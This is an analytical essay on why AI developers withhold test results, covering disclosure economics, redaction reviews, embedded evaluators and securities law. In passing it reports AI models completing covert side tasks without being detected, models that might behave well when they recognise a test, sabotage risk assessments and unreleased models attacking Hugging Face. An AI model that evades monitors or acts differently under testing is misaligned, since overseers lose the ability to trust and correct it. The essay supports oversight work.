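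Developers do withhold results, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if disclosure has a cost, firms with results below some threshold stay silent. Suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because the report helps its rivals. A developer scoring 20 ends up with 10 if it publishes. If everyone below 20 stays silent, buyers expect 10 from them too, so publishing is worthwhile only above 20. *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) notes, in summarising Verrecchia's result, that the threshold rises with the cost. In this example, a cost of 20 silences everyone below 40, and a cost of 50 silences everyone. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can survive unless some firms would rather have buyers assume the worst about them than bear the cost of publishing.

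Silence can also work when disclosure would not affect a company's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that managers are reluctant to release such information because the audience may not know whether the company has a result at all.

Take 200 developers, of which 100 have run a test. The 100 without a result have models that average 50, and they have nothing to publish. Among the others, those scoring below some threshold T also stay silent. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they expect the same score from every silent developer. A developer scoring exactly T gains nothing by publishing, which means that T must equal the average of the whole silent group:

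T = (100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T)

The solution is T = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41. Roughly 41 developers therefore hide scores that average 21, and buyers treat them as if they had scored 41. The developers that never ran the test bear part of the loss, because buyers also mark them down from 50 to 41.

For a dangerous ability, a high score is bad news, so developers withhold high scores instead of low ones. Developers with scores above about 59 stay silent, and readers treat a model that scored 95 as if it had scored 59. How much developers can hide depends on how sure readers are that a result exists.

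| Developers that have a result | Quality test: silent below | Danger test: silent above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 59 |
| 90% | 24 | 76 |
| 99% | 9 | 91 |

Readers can safely assume that a leading developer has run the well-known coding benchmarks, so a missing score looks suspicious. They are much less sure whether it has run a trial in which novices attempt a weapons protocol. Dye's argument therefore implies that developers arouse less suspicion by withholding results on dangerous capabilities than by withholding results on ordinary performance.

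The audience may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one player held private information and another had to guess it. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, since they seldom learn what a developer left out.

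A score that attracts an AI developer's customers may also alarm its regulators. Silence can be the safest choice when a company is unsure what its audience wants, a case discussed in *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In 1990, Alfred Wagenhofer studied a related problem, in which good news about a company might provoke someone else to harm it. In one outcome, summarised in Smith's Stanford University slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, the company publishes only moderate results. An AI developer in that position would want its model to look capable enough to attract customers without prompting regulators to restrict it.

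### Which motives have evidence behind them?

The theory explains when a developer benefits from staying silent. Working out why a particular developer did so requires company statements, staff accounts or behaviour that reveals its motives. The motives below are ordered by how well such evidence documents them, from best to least.

| Motive | What connects it to actual decisions |
|---|---|
| Secrecy from rivals | Companies admit it, and staff describe delayed papers |
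| Release speed | Public dates and the companies' own explanations |
| Sales and rankings | Companies published favourable scores; the motive is an inference |
| Advertising danger | A rival's accusation, and a warning published alongside benchmark scores |
| Avoiding regulation or liability | Researchers' inferences |
| Avoiding a costly threshold | The companies' own rules create the incentive, but known decisions point the other way |
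| Fundraising | Mostly timing |

### Secrecy from rivals

Anthropic cites commercial sensitivity as a reason for withholding details, and staff at Google DeepMind have described holds on "strategic" papers. A former DeepMind research scientist told the Financial Times that the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out", according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay.

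Why a danger score would help a competitor is less obvious. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation using a mathematical model. In the model, a developer finds proof that its AI has a dangerous ability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can fix the vulnerable software, which lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But dangerous abilities appear more often in advanced systems, so a rival that reads the warning learns that it may be falling behind and may speed up its own research. Developers with the most valuable leads lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

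In Ding's worked example, 18% of advanced developers with proof of danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. When Ding adds a confidential way to alert defenders, advanced developers report the danger publicly or privately in 31% of cases, and the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings. The private option keeps that rate low because advanced developers would stop warning publicly if the rival sped up more often.

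These percentages follow from numbers that Ding chose, and the paper does not show that any real developer withheld a warning for this reason. There is some evidence that rivals react to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But a company gains by announcing good news when the news leads competitors to produce less, and Smith gives major technological progress as an example of news that can have this effect.

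The same motive might lead developers to hoard safety research, including methods that would make other companies' models safer. *On closed-door AI safety research* sets out several ways a company could gain:

- Business customers value reliability, so a company may want to be the only one that can offer it.
- A company with private safety methods would be ready before its rivals if governments tightened the rules.
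- A company that found an effective but expensive safeguard, and chose not to use it, would avoid criticism by keeping it quiet.

When a developer keeps safety research private, other developers repeat the work, or release models that the unpublished methods would have made safer. The essay states confidently that companies keep some safety research private, but its explanation of why is much more tentative. Writing papers takes time, a lot of safety work is routine engineering, and some findings would help attackers. The essay acknowledges that such ordinary reasons may explain most of what stays unpublished.

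The essay collects conflicting accounts from staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on extreme risks, but added that the average colleague might feel more pressure. Steven Adler reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. At Anthropic, one senior researcher described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things" and said the main constraint was the effort involved. Adler's and the policy researcher's accounts suggest concern about OpenAI's image, but none of these people described a safety method that a company had hidden to keep an advantage. The clearest testimony comes from the self-driving car industry,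 where people interviewed for a 2025 study that the essay cites described safety knowledge as a private competitive edge.

### Speed and sales

Release speed explains late reports well. Google and OpenAI both treated early releases as too preliminary to need a safety document. Speed can also affect the tests themselves. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Grassley (2024) cited Washington Post reporting that the company's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet OpenAI's self-imposed May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had "squeezed" the process.

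A company with nothing to hide may still publish its test results late because it rushed to launch, though haste is a poor explanation for results that never appear. Even an innocent delay creates the kind of doubt that Dye described. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that for weeks after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing.

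Sales and rankings give developers a reason to choose among good results. The flattering scores that Meta and OpenAI publicised for Llama 4 and o3 are consistent with this motive but do not prove it. Meta denied boosting its scores artificially, and some of OpenAI's corrections to its Astra launch post helped its rivals.

Developers also publish many unflattering findings, which a sales motive alone would not lead them to do. Smith notes that managers in other industries disclose bad news more often than standard models of disclosure can explain, perhaps to earn a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits for disclosing it late.

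### Advertising danger

A developer might also gain by publicising how dangerous its model is. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing", as Ding recounts.

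Anthropic had published summaries of the model's benchmark scores with the warning, so the announcement did promote the model's abilities. But Altman runs a direct competitor, and Anthropic gave up immediate sales to the general public by restricting access. The makers of the affected software could also check whether the flaws were real. A sincere warning can also be good publicity, and the announcement alone can't show how much weight Anthropic gave to warning people and how much to publicity.

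In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 audit, all five developers with published risk tests covered both hacking and help with biological weapons. This is not what we would expect if marketing were the main reason for reporting danger. Developers would then publicise hacking skill, which customers will pay for, and say little about help with biological weapons, which they can't sell.

### Regulation, thresholds and investors

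A written finding of danger could help a plaintiff prove that a company knew about a risk. Wan and colleagues suggested fear of lawsuits as one reason developers report capabilities more readily than risks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, likewise expect developers to worry that outside assessors will find improprieties that create legal or reputational trouble. Neither group tied the concern to a particular withheld result. Liability can also encourage disclosure, since a company that hides a known danger may face a worse lawsuit later. Developers do not always resist regulation, either. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law.

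Capability thresholds create a more specific incentive, because a rating that triggers new safeguards or a halt in development delays the developer and costs it money. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy told Transformer that if AI reaches high risk levels within a few years, companies would probably break their safety policies, "at least in spirit". Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

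The publicly visible decisions mostly count against this suspicion. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra show that companies sometimes accept the drawbacks of a high rating. These examples can't rule out hidden cases, because a company that suppressed a result to stay below a threshold would leave no public rating for outsiders to question.

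The evidence is thinnest for fundraising. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. Karpf accepts that the concern behind them is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf is criticizing policy proposals, however, and identifies no test result that Anthropic kept from investors. The closest case remains the dispute over whether OpenAI shelved its Five Levels paper because of the AGI clause, which OpenAI denies.

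### Contracts that limit speech

Under Dye's argument, a developer can hide a bad result only while outsiders are unsure whether it exists. Evaluators, data suppliers and former employees could tell them it does, but contracts can prevent such disclosures.

Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI is a documented example, since Epoch AI needed permission to reveal the company's role in FrontierMath.

For embedded evaluators, Charnock and colleagues list four levels of publication: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information under narrow rules. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the cuts affected its conclusions, so readers would at least know if something important was missing.

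A developer may have influence over evaluators even without a confidentiality clause. Karpf argues that evaluators may depend on the company for pay or hope for a job there, and quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says the non-profit evaluator METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Some unfavourable findings have still become public. METR's three-week review of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and METR has written publicly about the exercise.

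OpenAI's former exit agreements went much further. In May 2024, Vox reported that they forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The company's documents also contained a provision for cancelling equity that employees had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

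Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also dropped the language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, unless the promises were mutual.

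Confidentiality agreements are standard at technology companies, so a former employee who is free to call OpenAI's testing inadequate may still be unable to publish the results that prove it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

That same month, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law. A follow-up letter to the agency, dated 1 July, alleged four violations:

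- The non-criticism clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up the payments that US law offers to whistleblowers.

The list comes from *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), published by Whistleblower Network News, which promotes a handbook by the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn. It contains the complainants' claims, not SEC findings. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine in July 2024 whether the SEC had opened an investigation. In August 2024, Grassley asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and records of any employee requests to speak to federal authorities.

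Even an employee with no restrictive contract may have little legal protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report illegal conduct, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, but the dangers described in the June letter were not illegal. Withholding an alarming test result may not be illegal either. California has since added protections for AI workers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

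## When is secrecy justified, and who can check it?

Confidentiality agreements protect some information that would be dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped novices make a virus could help other novices do the same. But readers can't judge whether a company had a good reason to withhold a result they haven't seen, so they depend on someone who has seen it. Since late 2025, a few developers have let outside evaluators read unredacted reports and, more recently, work inside their offices.

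### What can a developer reasonably keep back?

Security is the strongest reason for secrecy. If a model finds a way to break into widely used software, publishing the full details before the software's makers can fix the flaw would show every reader how to carry out the attack.

Test questions need protection because developers may train on public ones, even by accident, and later models can then score well from memory. A test's owner can avoid this by publishing only the scores and one sample question.

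Trade secrets are harder to judge. When Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears an AI race may welcome those redactions, but a company protecting its lead would make the same ones.

Early results can also be wrong. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about uncaught errors in Anthropic's other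 experiments.

These reasons justify withholding methods and evidence much more often than conclusions. In the earlier hypothetical trial, a new model doubled novices' success rate on a weapons protocol. The developer could keep the protocol and the model's answers secret and still publish the doubling, the number of participants and the margin of error. Attackers would learn little from those figures except that the model is worth trying. If the result is unsettled, the developer can announce that it is repeating the trial and publish the results when it has finished.

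Sometimes the conclusion itself is a useful clue, as it is for the rival in Ding's model of safety warnings. For example, other code-breakers who learn that someone has broken a particular cipher know where to look.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

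The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or exact discovery dates. They told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

The government spoke publicly before the companies did. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies announced on 2 December that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements could be true, because a flaw can endanger secrets that must last for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate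 risk. But readers didn't have the details they needed to reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

The US government gave outside confirmation by treating the discoveries as real and calling for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. The companies did not say whether government cryptographers had reproduced the attacks. The companies' own plans also suggest that they take the findings seriously, since they had expected to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now but have changed the target to the first half of 2027.

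Anthropic had been much more open in July, when the findings were less dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. If Anthropic's reason for secrecy is security, we would expect it to disclose more when findings are less dangerous.

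The case for withholding the methods is strong. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder on the public, because the names are part of the conclusion. Most organisations can manage without the names, since the advice is to move to the new standards whichever older algorithm is weak. Bitcoin holders are worse off, because bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics and the companies did not say whether the flaws affect that mathematics.

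The case for withholding the discovery dates is the weakest. The dates might help rivals estimate how fast the unreleased models work, but without them nobody outside the companies can check their claim that they reported the flaws "promptly".

Outsiders can sometimes check an attack without learning how it works. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. A company could also keep the code private and prove the attack works by signing messages that outsiders pick, though this would reveal which algorithm is weak. Subtler results, such as the faster attack on simplified AES, often need experts to check that a computer-verified proof states what its authors think it does.

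### What METR found behind the redactions

Safety reports pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. A developer blacks out a passage, and readers have to guess whether it matters. METR first reviewed such cuts in October 2025, when Anthropic gave it both the full and the redacted text of a report on sabotage, meaning the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the cuts by four criteria:

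- **Scope:** how much Anthropic removed, and what kind of information
- **Justification:** whether the reasons it gave were sound
- **Balance:** whether its interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing
- **Materiality:** whether any cut mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the cuts small and fair. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. Only the estimates and details of how much Anthropic had scaled up its models were material to METR's assessment. METR agreed that these could stay secret but asked Anthropic to summarise them, and the published report mentions that Anthropic had shared an estimate. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that an outsider has examined it.

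Anthropic gave METR the missing passages, a critical review by Anthropic staff, sample test data and interviews with employees. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic revised the report during the process, and METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, in early 2026, covered five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm. The redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions. But Anthropic had also told METR things privately that appeared in neither version of the report. METR did not review whether each of these should have been in the report, so it could vouch for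 the redactions but not for Anthropic's choice of what to include.

METR has usually objected most seriously to the published evidence. It thought the Opus 4.6 report did too little to show the limits of what the model could do unaided, because Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. It also worried that the model might behave well when it recognised a test.

In May 2026, METR (2026) was blunter about another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this claim. The survey was again too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which favoured its conclusion, though nothing suggests this was deliberate. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because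 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic had supplied results from its internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

By November, the redactions had become a much bigger obstacle. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

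Readers have to take the redacted evidence on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. For this reason, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to rely on auditors' verdicts (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Accountants apply agreed rules to a company's books, but researchers have no settled way to assess whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If two competent evaluators could interpret the same evidence differently, the public loses more when only one of them can see it.

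### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer of redactions starts from a report the company has written, while an embedded evaluator can look at the work behind it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment Dario Amodei made in September 2026. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

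Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. A METR team had started by 15 October, when Anthropic said that it was also working with SecureBio, the group behind the virology test, and talking to Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. A company with that power can remove much of the evidence for a conclusion it can't block, as the November assessment showed.

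Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
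|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment and internal tools | Its conclusions, without a veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | One report, with no results on models OpenAI keeps internal |
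| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the insides of models | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will have access to checkpoints and monitoring records.

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-level". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist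 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing results about internal models, which, unlike released models, the public can't test for itself. But OpenAI's safety committee, a board-level body with authority over the company, will receive the full findings.

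Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo has the right to describe its own limits, so it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This right is valuable because it removes some of the doubt that, in Dye's theory, lets a company stay silent without outsiders assuming the worst.

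### Who pays, and who is independent?

Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, but it has built so much of its work around Claude that it has a stake in Claude's reputation. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither is available yet.

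Transluce avoids part of this problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and must approve its staff. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea.

Personal ties can matter as much as money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if its staff had to meet the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. This is a fair objection to calling METR an auditor. But METR has published objections to Anthropic's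 evidence and suggested that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, which counts against the stronger suspicion that it tells the company what it wants to hear.

Competitors can test each other's models, and they have less reason to be lenient. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their publicly available models in the summer of 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Some of Anthropic's results favored its rival. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse. But extending the exchange to unreleased models would mean each company showing a direct rival the work it most wants to protect.

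### What an insider can see and what it can miss

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst problems, because the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face went wrong much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company can examine earlier checkpoints, check whether the monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and ask employees which results worried them. With broad enough access, the evaluator could also count the tests the company ran and compare them with those it published.

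METR has already tried a cross-company version of this work in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

More access also creates more places from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping evaluators on company premises and equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but this gives the companies more control over what the evaluators see.

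A company's control over what an evaluator sees matters most when the company has something to hide. Suppose it holds 200 test records, five of which contradict its public report. An evaluator who reads 40 of them at random has about a 32% chance of seeing none of the five. If the company chooses the 40, it can leave out all five. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

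## Does securities law reach a hidden capability assessment?

An embedded evaluator sees only what a developer agrees to show, but a court hearing a shareholder lawsuit can order the developer to hand over its files, and the SEC, the US securities regulator, can demand them in an investigation. However, securities law is meant to protect investors, and it doesn't require a company to tell even them everything it knows. Whether the law reaches an unpublished test result depends on how much the result matters to investors, what the company has said about the subject, and whom it has told.

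### Would an investor care?

Most of the rules cover only material facts. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a shareholder vote, a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, because companies would then bury shareholders in trivia.

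In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger. The Court applied the same definition to fraud cases. For events that may never happen, it told judges to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude. The invented figures below show how that might work for a developer worth $1 trillion.

| Internal finding | Chance | Loss if it happens | Chance × loss | Share of company's value |
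|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next model may cross a threshold that delays its release by a year | 20% | $100 billion | $20 billion | 2% |
| A weakness in security could let someone steal the company's best model | 1% | $400 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| New safeguards will need more computing power | 90% | $500 million | $450 million | 0.045% |

Courts use no fixed cut-off for materiality. The possible delay is probably material, and the computing bill almost certainly isn't. The theft is a harder case because the expected loss is only 0.4% of the company's value, but many investors would want to know about a 1% chance of losing 40%.

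Good news can be material too, including a private result showing that an unreleased model is far ahead of its rivals. The company may be free to keep the result private, but employees who know of it can't trade on it. Under a rule in the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), a person generally trades "on the basis of" inside information if they are aware of it when they buy or sell.

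### When may a company stay silent?

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, bans untrue statements of material fact. It also bans omitting a material fact when the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. It does not impose a general duty to disclose.

The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil. It had not warned investors that a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel could hurt demand. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell by about 41%. Investors sued, arguing that an SEC rule had required the company to report the trend. The Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission, meaning silence that doesn't make another statement misleading, can't support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Investors can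 still sue under that part over half-truths, and the SEC can still punish a company for breaking its reporting rules.

The invented developer's new model doubled novices' success on a weapons protocol. If the developer never mentions the subject, its silence is a pure omission. If it writes that "the model performs below expert level in weapons-related tasks", investors could call the sentence a half-truth. They would still have to prove that the missing result was material, that the developer knew or recklessly ignored that the sentence was misleading, and that they lost money because of it.

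The sentence could support a securities fraud claim even in a system card written for technical readers. In a 1998 case against the drug company Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that advertisements in medical journals could support such a claim, because market professionals might rely on them.

A risk warning can also be a half-truth if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data after the firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a suit over this wording to proceed, and the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but later dismissed the appeal without ruling on it. A developer that warns its models "could" help attackers takes a similar risk if its own tests have already shown that they do.

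Under these rules, publishing a partial system card can expose a developer to more legal risk than releasing a model without one, because the card gives plaintiffs hundreds of sentences that an omission might have made misleading. Anthropic has told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*.

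### "We judge the model to be below the threshold"

A capability rating is usually an opinion, and the law treats opinions more leniently than facts. In the leading case, *Omnicare* (2015), a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes had said it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

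Applied to the sentence "we judge the model to be below the threshold", the ruling would separate cases like these:

- The people who made the judgement privately think the model has crossed the threshold. The opinion is insincere, and the company may be liable.
- The company adds "after testing with our best tools" but gave the model no tools. The opinion contains a false fact.
- Testers allowed one attempt per task, or the company's outside evaluator had told it that the model was over the threshold. A reader would have assumed a sounder basis, so the omission may be misleading.
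- One junior researcher disagreed. This is probably not enough, because investors don't expect every fact a company knows to support its opinion.

The third case leaves the most room for argument. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a drug company had been optimistic about winning approval for a multiple sclerosis treatment but had not told investors that the regulator had repeatedly questioned the design of its trials. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit, partly because sophisticated investors know that companies and regulators discuss such problems. A developer could likewise argue that investors expect evaluators to disagree.

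Hedging makes an opinion even harder to challenge. Anthropic placed a model below its higher weapons threshold "with some uncertainty", and OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra. These hedges gave readers useful information and lowered the companies' legal risk.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The law is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable if the registration statement misstates a material fact, omits one that SEC rules require, or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled. Because omitting a required fact is enough for liability, Section 11 reaches some pure omissions, as the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*. Investors don't have to prove that the company intended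 to deceive them.

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June and published the statement on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering was the largest ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading opened at $111.50, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

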